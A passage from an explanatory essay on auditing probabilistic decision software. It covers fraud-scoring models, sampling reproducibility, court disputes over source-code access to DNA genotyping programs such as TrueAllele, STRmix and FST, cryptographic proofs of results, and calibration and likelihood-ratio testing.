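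Suppose the fraud model has a third sign with the same probabilities as the other two, all three signs are independent, and the agency flags claims with a fraud probability above 10%. A claim with exactly two of the signs has a 25.6% probability of fraud, while a claim with only one has a 0.2% probability. The whole model then reduces to one rule, under which the agency flags any claim with at least two of the three signs. A reviewer following the diagram checks the first two signs, stops if both are present or both are absent, and otherwise checks the third.

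Software can use such a diagram to find the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are. For a claimant with all three signs, any two are enough, so she would need to disprove at least two to change the decision. Knowing this is more useful than knowing that the three signs have equal weights. But if an agency showed her only one of the three possible pairs, she might think the remaining sign didn't matter.

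Because the diagram covers every possible claim, an auditor can also use it to prove things about the model as a whole, for example that an extra warning sign never causes the model to clear a claim it would otherwise have flagged. Testing a sample of claims could not prove this. The method needs a separate branch for "not checked" if records may be incomplete, and some networks produce diagrams too large to build or read. The diagram also leaves out the probabilities, so a claim barely over the threshold looks the same as a near-certain fraud. If the original model wrongly treats the signs as independent, the diagram will reproduce its mistakes.

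### Do explanations help people find errors?

There is some evidence that they help developers. Elvira, a program that several Spanish universities created for building Bayesian networks, colours each arrow according to its effect. An arrow is positive if higher values of the first variable make higher values of the second more likely, whatever the values of the second variable's other direct influences. If someone swapped the 90% and the 5% in the fraud model, the arrow from fraud to the warning sign would change from positive to negative, and an expert would probably notice. But if someone typed 50% instead of 5%, the arrow would stay positive, so the colour would not reveal the mistake.

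Elvira can also store several cases and colour each variable by whether its probability rose or fell between them. A reviewer could enter a claim with an address mismatch, add a recent move, and check that the probability of fraud falls.

Lacave and Díez reviewed explanation methods because they wanted to add one to Prostanet, a network for diagnosing prostate cancer. They report that developers used explanations from the program Elvira to debug HEPAR II, a network for diagnosing liver disease. *Explanation of Bayesian Networks and Influence Diagrams in Elvira* (Lacave, Luque and Díez, 2007) describes how Elvira's explanations have helped in building medical models. These reports come from people involved with the software, and they concern builders who could compare each explanation with what they or their medical experts already knew, which an outside reviewer may not be able to do.

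*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024) presents a method that breaks a network's reasoning into separate arguments, ranks them by strength and puts them into sentences. In a medical evaluation, users considered its explanations significantly more useful for understanding the reasoning than those of an existing method. But people can find an explanation useful and still miss a wrong probability. A more direct test would put errors into some networks and compare how many of them reviewers found with and without explanations. It would also need to count how often reviewers objected to correct networks.

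The difference matters because developers have often wanted explanations to win users' acceptance. A survey of 200 physicians by the MYCIN team found that good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists persuasion among the purposes of explanation, alongside understanding and debugging. Lacave and Díez point out that users also need explanations to reject wrong advice. An explanation that makes doctors more willing to accept both good and bad advice has persuaded them without helping them check it.

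### When the calculation is too large to do exactly

So far, the software has calculated its probabilities exactly. In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A method that was fast for every network would also give fast solutions to a large family of other hard problems. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximation is also NP-hard if the method must guarantee a given accuracy for every network and every set of evidence.

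These results concern the worst case, and many networks of practical size are easy to calculate exactly, including CHILD, despite its huge number of combinations. The difficulty depends more on how the variables are connected than on how many there are. Exact methods typically divide the variables into groups and work through a table for each group. A group of ten yes-or-no variables needs 1,024 entries, but a group of 40 needs more than a trillion. A network with a thousand variables can therefore be easy if the groups stay small, while one with a hundred can be impossible if nearly every variable influences every other.

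A developer who says that exact calculation is impossible should therefore be able to state how large the groups are in this network. If an exact answer can't be calculated, the reviewer can still ask the developer to run the approximate method on smaller networks and compare its results with exact ones. This would reveal some programming errors but wouldn't establish how accurate the method is on the full network.

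### Why two runs can give different answers

Many approximate methods use random sampling. In the simplest version, the software generates random claims from the network's tables, discards those that don't match the evidence, and calculates the share of frauds among the rest. If it generates 10,000 claims for the original fraud model, about 106 will show both signs. The correct answer is 76.6%, but with so few matching claims the standard error is about four percentage points, so roughly a third of runs would give an answer below 72.5% or above 80.7%. Making the error ten times smaller, or 0.4 points, takes a hundred times as many samples, or a million claims.

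Small differences matter most near a threshold. The pensioner with both signs, at 49.4%, is just below the 50% threshold. With 10,000 simulated claims, nearly half the runs would put her over it. Even with a million, about one run in five would. The agency could flag her on one run and clear her on the next, with no change to the evidence, the model or the program.

More elaborate methods avoid discarding so many samples. In Markov chain Monte Carlo, which some probabilistic genotyping programs use, the software starts with one possible solution and makes a series of random changes to it. Early samples depend on the starting point, so developers usually discard them. If the software gets stuck among one group of solutions, its answers may look stable and still be wrong. Starting several runs from different points can help reveal this.

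To repeat a run exactly, a reviewer needs the random seed, the number a program uses to generate its sequence of apparently random numbers. The reviewer also needs the evidence, the model and software versions, the number of samples, the starting point and the number of early samples discarded. When a program divides the work among several processors, the order in which they finish can change the result slightly, so the record should include the hardware and how the program used it.

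An exact repeat confirms that the program produced the number in the file, but doesn't show how much that number depends on chance. To measure this, the reviewer has to run the program many times with different seeds and compare the spread of the results with the number's distance from the threshold. The developer should also fix the seed in advance, for example by deriving it from the case number, and keep a log of every run. Otherwise an agency that wanted to flag the pensioner could try seeds until one put her above 50%, then file that run with complete, reproducible records.

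## Must reviewers see the source code, or is testing enough?

The hardest disputes over access concern probabilistic genotyping software, which laboratories use to analyze mixed DNA samples. Prosecutors present its likelihood ratios as evidence in criminal trials. Some developers refuse to give defendants the source code and say that anyone who doubts the program can test it instead.

### What the software does, and what stays secret

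A laboratory examines DNA at a standard set of places on the chromosomes, called loci, and gets a chart with a peak for each genetic variant it detects. If several people touched the same gun, their peaks overlap. Some variants may be missing because there was too little DNA, and some peaks may come from contamination. The software tries combinations of genetic profiles that could have produced the chart and calculates how well each combination fits. For each locus, it divides the probability of the data if the suspect contributed by the probability if an unrelated person did instead, and it multiplies these ratios together.

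Most of the American cases below involve TrueAllele or STRmix. Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company, developed TrueAllele, and government scientists in New Zealand and Australia developed STRmix. Both have published their methods. Cybergenetics treats its source code, about 170,000 lines, as a trade secret, and says that at least ten other groups have built similar software.

The code determines many details that a published method does not specify, such as what the fraud program does about a warning sign that nobody has checked.

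### The case for testing

Pennsylvania police found a gun in a bag with the ID of Hunter Anderson, a parolee. The state laboratory found several people's DNA on the gun but could not tell whether Anderson's was included. Cybergenetics ran TrueAllele on the laboratory's data and reported a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. Anderson pleaded guilty to unlawful possession but kept the right to appeal over the DNA evidence. Bove (2026), writing for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that appeal on 26 March in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*.

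Anderson's lawyers did not get the source code, but they had received:

- the algorithm that guides TrueAllele's calculations
- the use of a computer running the program
- the DNA profiles from the gun and from Anderson, and about 27,000 others from a university laboratory
- records of tests on the program's main components
- a log of changes to the code, including bug fixes

The trial judge had to decide whether the method was reliable enough for a jury to hear about it, which is a lower standard than correctness. One factor is whether other people can test the method. Bove reasoned that they can, because a laboratory can mix DNA from known people and see whether TrueAllele picks out the right ones. Others had done this, and the government presented 42 validation studies and similar results from other programs. In his view, the source code is only a programming-language version of an algorithm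 that the defence already had.

A defence expert testified that software contains an average of six errors per thousand lines. At that rate, TrueAllele would have about a thousand errors. Bove answered that nobody had connected this average to TrueAllele or shown that any error affected a likelihood ratio. One of Anderson's experts had read TrueAllele code in an earlier case, *United States v. Ellis*, but did not name a specific fault at the hearing.

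Anderson also argued that it was unfair to convict people with software they could not inspect. The court took this seriously but replied that "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device". *Daubert* is the Supreme Court case that sets the federal test for scientific evidence, and discovery is how each side obtains information from the other. At a reliability hearing, the judge decides whether the government has proved enough, while other rules determine what it must hand over. For example, prosecutors must disclose evidence that helps the defence, and a judge can exclude an expert who refuses to answer questions.

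This distinction is sound, but the disclosure duties the court listed mainly cover information in the prosecution team's possession, and prosecutors do not normally have a vendor's source code. The algorithm is not a full substitute for the code, because a program can depart from its algorithm. The court suggested that the defence could compare the change log with the openly available code of other genotyping programs, but another developer's code would not reveal a mistake in TrueAllele.

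### The case for reading the code

Five years earlier, the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey had accepted the argument for access in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). In April 2017, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along his route. TrueAllele linked him to both. Pickett asked for the source code so that an expert could examine it before his lawyers cross-examined Mark Perlin, the founder of Cybergenetics.

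The appeal judges ordered the company to provide the source code under a protective order, which lets an expert see confidential material but not pass it on. "Hiding the source code is not the answer," they wrote. Under their ruling, a defendant facing evidence from novel genotyping software can get the code and the development records, such as bug reports and test results, after showing a particular need for them. A trial judge weighs whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's secrets, and anything unusual about the case.

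Their most important argument was that a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with. A laboratory can check a breathalyser against a blood test, but no instrument measures how strongly a DNA mixture points to one man. Tests on known mixtures show whether the program tends to support the right people, but they are much weaker evidence that a reported ratio is the right size. If a coding error turned a ratio of 11.5 million into 11.5 trillion for a man who had touched the gun, the program would still pass a test that only checked whether it included him.

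The judges also looked closely at who had done the testing. The prosecution relied on 36 validation studies, seven of them peer-reviewed. Perlin was an author of six of those seven and had advised on the other. None of the 36 studies tested whether the code correctly carried out the published method. The civil rights group Upturn said that the version used against Pickett was newer than all the studies.

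Eighteen courts had already refused to order independent review of TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey judges called these rulings a "house of cards" because they thought that many had simply repeated a 2012 Pennsylvania decision, which had accepted Perlin's own assurance that validation studies were the best test.

Cybergenetics had offered to let Pickett's expert, Nathan Adams, read the code. Under its original terms, he would have worked under video surveillance, taken notes only by hand and given them to the company afterwards. Any breach would have meant an automatic $1 million penalty. The company later dropped some conditions but kept the handwriting rule and the liability. Perlin had estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read the whole program. He meant this as an argument against reviewing the code, but the judges took it as proof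 that an expert limited to handwritten notes could not review it adequately. Adams also wanted to run the code.

The two rulings conflict only in part, because they addressed different questions. *Pickett* concerned what a defendant may obtain, in a state with unusually broad discovery rules whose courts had not yet accepted TrueAllele. It did not find the program unreliable. *Anderson* concerned whether the government had already shown enough. The rulings disagree about which experts' acceptance matters. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, treated computer science as one of the relevant fields, while Bove considered it enough that forensic DNA specialists accept the software.

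### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

The best evidence for reading the code comes from the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program that New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed for its own use and tested on more than 400 samples. A state commission approved it in December 2010, according to the office's slides (2014). The office began using FST in April 2011, took it offline almost immediately, and brought back a modified version in June. For more than five years, it refused to let defence experts examine the code.

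In 2016, a federal judge ordered the laboratory to hand over the code, and defence experts found a function that no publication had mentioned. For each locus, the function added up the frequencies of the observed variants in each of four reference groups. If any of the four sums reached 97%, the program left that locus out of the calculation without telling the user. The laboratory had apparently added the function as a quick fix because the sums sometimes exceeded 100%, which should be impossible.

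Suppose one locus has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which counts against the suspect having contributed DNA, and the other loci together give 3,000. The full result is 0.2 × 3,000 = 600, which the laboratory's scale described as "strong" support. Dropping the contrary locus raises the result to 3,000, or "very strong" support. If the dropped locus instead had a ratio of 5 and the others together gave 300, dropping it would lower the result from 1,500 to 300.

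The laboratory maintained in 2017 that the change did not affect its methodology and so did not need the commission's approval. To measure the effect, Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, ran the program with and without the function. They used the 439 mixtures from the laboratory's validation study and compared each with its true contributors.

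| | Total | Affected |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtures in which the program dropped at least one locus | 439 | 104 (23.7%) |
| Comparisons with a true contributor in which the verbal description changed | 1,245 | 36 (2.9%) |

Matthews and colleagues compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them, and found that the function often discarded information that would have helped the innocent person. They found no sign that the laboratory had set out to harm defendants, and blamed sloppy repairs and a lack of oversight. Their team included Adams, who had examined FST's code for the defence, and two lawyers from the Legal Aid Society, which had fought for access, so it was not neutral.

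*Pickett* oversimplifies in describing the function as making FST overestimate the likelihood of guilt. In *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool*, Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues (2020) built a near copy of the model and applied it to three-person mixtures. On average, dropping a locus with six different variants favoured the suspect, while dropping one with five worked against the suspect. The team included two of STRmix's developers, so it had its own connection to the debate.

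The laboratory had used FST in about 1,350 criminal investigations by 2017. The commission had approved the program before the change, and ordinary tests on known mixtures could easily have missed the change because most results still looked reasonable. Since the program did not match its published description, a reviewer could have found the fault without the code by recalculating results from that description, but FST gave no warning that a locus was missing.

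### The faults in STRmix

The history of STRmix supports the view that testing is enough. The judges in *Pickett* wrote that analysts had discovered coding errors in STRmix after a court forced its developers to reveal the code, but later in the same opinion they accepted that testing had detected the errors first.

The size of the errors is also in dispute. Two computer scientists, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, told the court that reviewers had found at least 13 coding faults, one of which affected 60 criminal cases and required new likelihood ratios in 24. But the judges cited a newspaper report that the original and corrected ratios appeared to be the same. In a later case, *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, Lemieux (2025) found that Heimdahl's claims about recalculated ratios were inaccurate and that he had taken them from the press. The figures of 60 and 24 are therefore not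 safe to rely on.

John Buckleton, who helped develop STRmix, testified in that case that users had reported faults and that his team publishes them all on its website. He considered them minor. Many were in peripheral functions that did not affect the likelihood ratio, and he knew of none that had affected a criminal case. Steven Myers, a forensic scientist at the California Department of Justice, found three faults by repeating every step of STRmix's calculations in Excel. He could do this without the source code because STRmix prints the steps.

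Myers's method falls between the two positions in the court cases. He needed only the inputs, the formulas and enough intermediate results to check the arithmetic. He could do this without seeing the source code or knowing who had really contributed to a sample. This partly answers the objection in *Pickett* that a likelihood ratio has no true value, because the specification still determines a right answer.

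STRmix's developers argue that people usually notice a fault because a result looks odd, and that reading the code then helps find the cause. This is plausible, but their record of faults can't show which method works better. More than a hundred laboratories use the program, while only a few outsiders have read its code, usually for a short time and under restrictions, so users would find most of the faults even if both methods were equally good.

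### Does the check have to be independent?

Paul Caneiro faced trial for the 2018 murders of four members of a family in Colts Neck, New Jersey. He asked the court to exclude DNA evidence from two versions of STRmix, arguing in part that nobody independent had verified and validated the software. Judge Lemieux heard twelve days of testimony and argument, then denied the request in March 2025.

The dispute centred on IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software. It sets stricter requirements for systems whose failure would do more harm. At the strictest level, it calls for independent testers who did not write the software, who report to a different manager, and whose budget the developer does not control.

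Buckleton argued that STRmix substantially met these conditions. An outside company writes the current code, separate teams at his institute test it, and the government sets the institute's salaries. He also pointed out that the standard is voluntary. Adams, testifying for the defence, gave STRmix the lowest rating for independence because the institute takes part in both development and testing. "You comply or you don't," he said, although he accepted that STRmix came closer than any other genotyping program. The South Australian agency that helped create STRmix also has a financial interest in it, receiving about $1 million a year from licence sales, according to Buckleton.

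The defence experts thought the strictest level should apply because a wrong result could send an innocent person to prison. Lemieux disagreed. He reasoned that nobody may have time to prevent a crash when an aircraft's autopilot fails, but a wrong likelihood ratio does not lead directly to a conviction, because an expert has to explain it, the defence can challenge it, and a jury decides. He found no rule requiring independent verification, and considered it more important that many laboratories had tested the program on their own samples.

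His argument depends on the defence being able to discover the mistake. With FST, lawyers cross-examined witnesses for years without knowing that the program dropped loci. The judge also said that verification has nothing to do with whether a program works reliably, because it only checks that the product is what the customer asked for. In engineering, verification usually means checking that software meets its specification, and FST did not meet its own.

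Caneiro's experts had access to STRmix's code and found no bugs, but neither had searched it thoroughly. Adams had three days and could not get a working copy to run. The judge criticised him for not asking the developers for more help in the eight months before he submitted his report. Paul Martin, another software engineer, had "surfed" the code to judge its general quality, which he thought was quite good. Lemieux accepted that passing such a review does not prove a program reliable.

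Caneiro's lawyer, who had trained in STRmix, ran the program in court on a sample from which a private laboratory had excluded a member of the victims' family. STRmix gave a ratio of 9,730 in favour of including that person. The laboratory's analyst was alarmed at first, then explained that she had excluded the person under an old rule for reading unclear peaks, and that her colleagues had since changed the rule. The ratio was also below the level at which the laboratory reports a result. Reading the source code could not have revealed this disagreement, because it came from the laboratory's procedure.

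### When the government owns the software

Trade secrecy is a weaker argument for withholding source code when a public body owns the program and does not sell it. In Spain, electricity suppliers use a government program called BOSCO to check whether a household qualifies for a discount on its bills. BOSCO applies fixed legal rules and contains no probabilities.

Civio, a Spanish foundation that works for open government, asked for the source code in 2018. The national transparency council told the ministry to release the technical specification and test results, but not the code. Civio said even these documents showed that BOSCO would refuse the discount to some people entitled to it. Two lower courts upheld the decision to withhold the code.

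In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court overruled the lower courts and recognised Civio's right to BOSCO's source code. The government had cited intellectual property and also security, since BOSCO draws on sensitive personal data, but the court decided that neither justified secrecy in this case. It reasoned that publication might expose weaknesses but also gives officials a reason to build secure software and lets outsiders find flaws. It also held that people need to be able to check how programs that determine their rights work.

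This goes well beyond *Pickett*, under which a defendant's expert gets the code but must keep it confidential. Civio, which was not applying for a discount, relied on the public's general right to government information, so it did not have to show that BOSCO had harmed it. Public ownership does not guarantee access, though. New York City owned FST, and its laboratory still fought disclosure for years.

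Reviewers can also learn more from BOSCO's code than from a probability model's. A lawyer and a programmer can compare each of BOSCO's rules with the law. They could read the fraud program's percentages in its code, but they couldn't tell from the code whether the percentages were right.

### Protective orders and outside testers

A protective order can satisfy both sides if the expert has enough time and a working copy of the program. The judges in *Pickett* pointed to a model order from a federal court in California that handles valuable patent disputes. The order lets experts print parts of the code and imposes no automatic financial penalty. If companies can safely show code to experts hired by a competitor, they can probably show it to experts hired by a defendant.

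The disadvantage is that experts may be unable to share what they learn outside the case. Adams told the court in *Caneiro* that earlier orders prevented him from describing what he had seen in previous reviews of STRmix, and the judge gave little weight to his hints about serious flaws. In *Anderson*, the court held it against the defence that an expert who had seen TrueAllele's code in *Ellis* reported no specific fault, and that nobody had asked to lift the order in that case. The public learned the details of FST only because the news organisation ProPublica and a Yale law clinic persuaded the judge to unseal the code.

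A single independent review could serve many defendants. In 2008, New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered the maker of the Alcotest, a breathalyser, to disclose its code for such a review, which found significant errors. A federal court in Minnesota similarly appointed a neutral expert to report on the science behind STRmix. He concluded that the program worked very well when laboratories used it as they had in the published studies, but he assessed the method and did not review the code.

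Outsiders also need more than permission to test a program. FST could only handle cases through a web page, so Matthews and colleagues had to write scripts to run more than a thousand comparisons. They also needed the source code to switch off the hidden function. With only a finished copy of the program, they could have looked for strange results but could not have isolated the cause as easily.

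### Proving a result without showing the model

A developer can also use cryptography to keep the model secret while proving that a particular result came from it. Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed this for automated public decisions in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017).

In the fraud scorecard, every claim starts at −46 points, each of the two warning signs adds 29, and the agency flags any claim that scores zero or more. Suppose the agency wants to hide these point values from fraudsters, while a claimant wants proof that the agency didn't make up a harsher scorecard for her.

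**Step 1: the agency commits to the card.** A commitment works like a sealed envelope that the agency hands over in advance. Nobody else can read the number inside, and the agency can't change it. To commit to a number m, the agency picks a secret random number r and publishes

C = g^m × h^r

Here g and h are public numbers, and the calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a very large prime. The random number r hides m. The agency could pretend that C contained a different number only if it knew which power of g equals h, and nobody has a practical way to work this out if the numbers are properly chosen.

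The agency publishes a commitment for each item on the card before it handles any claims. The random numbers here are short, but real ones have dozens of digits.

| Item | Secret points | Secret random number | Published commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | −46 | 7,310 | g^−46 × h^7310 |
| Sign 1 present | 29 | 2,894 | g^29 × h^2894 |
| Sign 2 present | 29 | 5,127 | g^29 × h^5127 |

The public sees only the value of each commitment, one long number, and not the powers that produced it. A complete card would also need commitments for signs that are absent.

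**Step 2: the claimant combines the commitments.** Her claim shows both signs, so she multiplies all three published numbers. Multiplying powers adds the exponents, so the result is a commitment to her score:

g^(−46 + 29 + 29) × h^(7310 + 2894 + 5127) = g^12 × h^15331

**Step 3.** The agency opens the total by telling her that her score is 12 and the combined random number is 15,331. She calculates g^12 × h^15331 herself and checks that it matches. She now knows that her score came from the published card, although she has not seen the points for any item.

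This still leaks information. A claimant with only the first sign would learn that her score was −17. If the two women compared scores, they would learn that the second sign is worth 29 points. To prevent this, the agency has to prove that a score is at least zero without revealing the score.

**Step 4: the agency proves only that the score is high enough.** It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The agency writes 12 as a six-digit binary number, 001100, which means 8 + 4. It publishes a commitment to each digit and proves that each one is either 0 or 1. The claimant can then combine these commitments, weighting each by its digit's place value, and check that the result matches the commitment to her score. Six binary digits can only represent numbers from 0 to 63, so the agency could not do this for a score of −17.

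The proof for each digit relies on a short exchange. Take the simplest case, in which the agency wants to prove that a commitment D contains zero. D is then equal to h^r, and the agency shows that it knows r without disclosing it:

1. The agency picks a new random number k and sends A = h^k.
2. The claimant replies with a random number c.
3. The agency sends s = k + c × r.
4. The claimant checks that h^s = A × D^c.

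The random k hides r in the agency's answer. If D contained anything other than zero, the agency could answer at most one value of c, and it has to send A before it learns the claimant's choice. A slightly longer version of the proof shows that a commitment contains either 0 or 1 without revealing which. In practice, software usually calculates c from the earlier messages with a hash function, whose output nobody can predict, so the agency can attach a finished proof to its letter for anyone to check.

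### What the proofs cost, and what they leave open

An ordinary computer can produce such a proof for a scorecard in a fraction of a second, but larger models take much longer. In *Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy* (2020), Zhang, Fang and colleagues took 250 seconds to prove how accurately a hidden decision tree with 1,029 nodes classified 5,000 test cases. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, using specialised methods and a powerful graphics processor.

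A genotyping program would be a difficult case because it combines a lot of code with many random steps. Tools that can prove the output of almost any program often multiply the computing work by many thousands. At a factor of 10,000, a one-hour analysis would take about 14 months on one processor. A developer could divide the work among many machines or prove only selected parts of the calculation. The developer would also have to commit to the random seed in advance, so that it could not choose among runs with different seeds.

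Even a perfect proof does not show whether the model is sound or its inputs are true. If the two warning signs overlapped, the agency could still prove that it had followed its card exactly. If a register had the wrong address for the claimant, the proof would show that the agency correctly added 29 points for a sign that should not have counted. In a DNA case, a proof would not show that the analyst had chosen the right number of contributors.

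What a proof establishes also depends on how much of the method is public. The public knows that the fraud card adds up points, so the proof shows that the agency followed this rule with its hidden numbers. If New York's laboratory had committed to all of FST as a secret program, it could have produced valid proofs for every case, including those in which the program dropped a locus. The laboratory would have needed a new commitment when it changed the program in 2011, which would have revealed that something had changed. A court could have exposed the hidden function only by demanding proof that each result followed the published method.

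## How can a stated probability be checked against reality?

Suppose the agency reports a 76.6% probability of fraud for a claim with both warning signs, and an investigation then clears the claimant. The model could still be right, because a correct figure of 76.6% means that 23.4% of such claims are honest. A single outcome can only refute a probability of 0% or 100%. To test any other figure, an auditor has to collect many claims with the same stated probability and count how many are fraudulent.

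### A calibration table

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so that about 77 of every 100 claims at 76.6% are fraudulent. Suppose, as before, that half of the honest claimants who show the first sign also show the second, but the model treats the signs as independent. The agency investigates 20,000 claims, whatever their scores, and compares the results with the model:

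| Signs present | Stated probability | Claims | Frauds expected | Frauds found | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 76.6% | 657 | 503 | 162 | 24.7% |
| One | 1.9% | 1,026 | 19 | 36 | 3.5% |
| Neither | 0.01% | 18,317 | 2 | 2 | 0.01% |

The model's probabilities are accurate for claims with neither sign, which make up more than 90% of the total, but badly wrong for the claims the agency acts on. Chance can't explain the error in the first row, because if 76.6% were correct, the number of frauds among 657 claims would nearly always be within about 30 of 503. Smaller errors take more cases to find. If the true frequency were 70%, ten claims would provide almost no evidence of the error, and a reliable test would need a few hundred.

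### Scoring the predictions

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a fraud and 0 for an honest claim. Lower scores are better. A claim given a 76.6% probability of fraud adds (1 − 0.766)² = 0.055 if it is fraudulent and 0.766² = 0.587 if it is honest. The 162 frauds and 495 honest claims in the first row therefore add about 299. The other two rows add 35 and 2, and dividing the total by 20,000 gives a score of 0.0168.

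That number means little until the auditor compares it with the scores of other predictions for the same claims:

| Prediction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The model's probabilities | 0.0168 |
| 1% for every claim | 0.0099 |
| The observed frequencies in the table above | 0.0079 |

The agency would have scored better by ignoring the signs and giving every claim a 1% probability. Most of the model's penalty comes from the 495 honest people it rated as probable frauds.

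A developer can't improve the expected score by exaggerating or by playing safe. If the true frequency in a group of claims is p and the model states q, the average score for the group is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term is the penalty for poor calibration, and it is zero only when q equals p. The first term remains even then, and it shrinks only if the model can divide the claims into groups whose frequencies are closer to 0% or 100%.

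### What good calibration can hide

A model that gives every claim a 1% probability of fraud is perfectly calibrated if 1% of claims are fraudulent, but it is useless for deciding which claims to investigate. Its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. An auditor therefore needs to measure both calibration and how well the model separates fraudulent claims from honest ones.

A model that is well calibrated overall can also be badly wrong for a particular group. Suppose the agency corrects the model, so that claims with both signs now get 24.7%. Of the 657 claims, 219 come from students, who move house often, and only ten of these are fraudulent. The other 438 include 152 frauds. The combined fraud rate is still 24.7%, but it is 4.6% for students and 34.7% for everyone else. A student with both signs gets a probability more than five times too high, and the auditor will notice only by checking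 students separately.

A model that is calibrated within each group can still have different error rates for different groups. For example, a program might give everyone either a 60% or a 20% probability of reoffending, with both figures accurate for two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people get 60%, and in group B, 200 do. Of the 600 people in group A who will not reoffend, 200 (33%) have the high score, compared with 80 of the 720 (11%) in group B. The dispute over COMPAS involved the same conflict. ProPublica looked at errors among people who did not reoffend, while the company behind COMPAS pointed out that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. When groups reoffend at different rates and predictions are imperfect, a program generally can't be equal on both measures.

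### Testing likelihood ratios without a true value

An auditor can't check a likelihood ratio in the same way. In *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a 2024 review for the US standards agency NIST, Butler, Iyer and colleagues concluded that no single, true ratio exists for a DNA sample. Analysts can assign different values to the same evidence because they use different data, models and assumptions. But genuine likelihood ratios must follow certain rules as a group, and an auditor can test whether a system's ratios follow them by using people known not to have contributed to a mixture.

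Let H1 be the hypothesis that a person contributed and H2 that they did not. For each possible result E, the ratio is P(E | H1) / P(E | H2). To find the average ratio among non-contributors, multiply each ratio by how often that result occurs among them and add up:

Σ P(E | H2) × P(E | H1) / P(E | H2) = Σ P(E | H1) = 1

P(E | H2) cancels, and the remaining probabilities cover every possible result, so they add up to 1. If some results are impossible for a non-contributor, the average is below 1. In the fraud example, the first sign gives 5% of honest claims a ratio of 18 and the other 95% a ratio of 0.105, so the average is 0.05 × 18 + 0.95 × 0.105, or about 1.

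This limits how often innocent people can get high ratios. If one non-contributor in ten had a ratio of 100 or more, those people alone would raise the average to at least 10, since no ratio is negative. To keep the average at 1, a ratio of x or more can occur at most once in x trials in the long run:

P(ratio ≥ x | H2) ≤ 1/x

*A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (Gill, Benschop and colleagues, 2021) discusses this limit and a stricter test. Its authors helped develop EuroForMix, DNAStatistX and STRmix, three of the programs in use.

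The model with the overlapping warning signs would fail the test. It gives a claim with both signs a ratio of 324. A ratio that high should occur at most once in 324 honest claims, but because the signs overlap, it occurs once in 40. The average ratio among honest claims is about 8.2 instead of 1. The auditor can find this fault using only claims known to be honest.

However, a program that gave everyone a ratio of 1 would pass, because the limit only rules out ratios that are too high too often. Calibration is a stricter test. A ratio of 100 should be 100 times as common among true contributors as among non-contributors, and likewise for every other value. In the faulty fraud model, the ratio of 324 appears in 81% of fraudulent claims and 2.5% of honest ones, so it is only 32.4 times as common among fraudulent claims. Gill and colleagues report that researchers have applied calibration tests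 to STRmix and EuroForMix.

Very large ratios are the hardest to test. Butler and colleagues quote an estimate that checking a ratio of a billion would take more than a billion comparisons with non-contributors. Importance sampling makes the test feasible. The tester generates many profiles that resemble the mixture and gives each a small weight based on how rare it would be in the population. But the weights depend on assumptions about how common each genetic variant is and how variants combine. If the program makes the same assumptions, the test can't show that they are wrong.

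### One in 146 trillion

In the *Anderson* gun case, TrueAllele's ratio was 11.5 trillion. If the model is right, someone who never touched the gun would get a ratio that high at most once in 11.5 trillion trials. According to Bove, Mark Perlin of Cybergenetics gave the trial court a false-positive rate of 0.005%, or one in 20,000, from a study he had led with Virginia's state forensic laboratory, and estimated a rate of about one in 146 trillion for a ratio as high as Anderson's. He put the error rate of human analysts at 2% to 6%.

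The Virginia false positive rate of 0.005% is large enough to check by experiment. *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (Perlin, Dormer and colleagues, 2014) reports 111 comparisons between reference samples and 92 mixtures from 72 criminal cases. One error in 111 would be 0.9%, so the 0.005% must come from a much larger set of comparisons, presumably with people unconnected to the cases. It also covers false positives of every size, while the court wanted to know about a ratio in the trillions.

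No experiment could confirm the second figure. Suppose Anderson's lawyers had used the 27,000 or so university profiles available to them for 27,000 independent trials with non-contributors, and had found no false positive. If the true false-positive rate is q, the probability of this result is

(1 − q)^27,000

which falls to 5% when q is about one in 9,000. With 95% confidence, the lawyers could therefore say only that the rate was below about one in 9,000. Supporting a rate of one in 146 trillion in this way would take about 437 trillion trials, or more than 50,000 for every person alive. Comparing all 27,000 people with the mixture from the gun would be less informative than 27,000 independent trials, because one mistake in interpreting that mixture could affect every comparison.

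The figure of one in 146 trillion therefore depends on the model. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) explain in *Commentary on*, a letter about another case, that TrueAllele constructs distributions of likelihood ratios and calculates error rates from them. If the model is wrong for a sample, the error rate calculated from it can be wrong for the same reason.

Cybergenetics (2025) argues that a single error rate is "simplistic" because errors become rarer as ratios become more extreme. Its slides on another gun case list 20 tests in which a contributor supplied 1% to 5% of the DNA. In seven of them (35%), TrueAllele's ratio wrongly pointed towards exclusion. The most extreme of these seven ratios was about 1 in 3,000, while the ratio for the gun was about 1 in 72 million. The company is right that a 35% error rate would be misleading for such a strong result. But 20 tests are too few to measure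 how often a wrong result that strong occurs, so that rate also has to come from the model.

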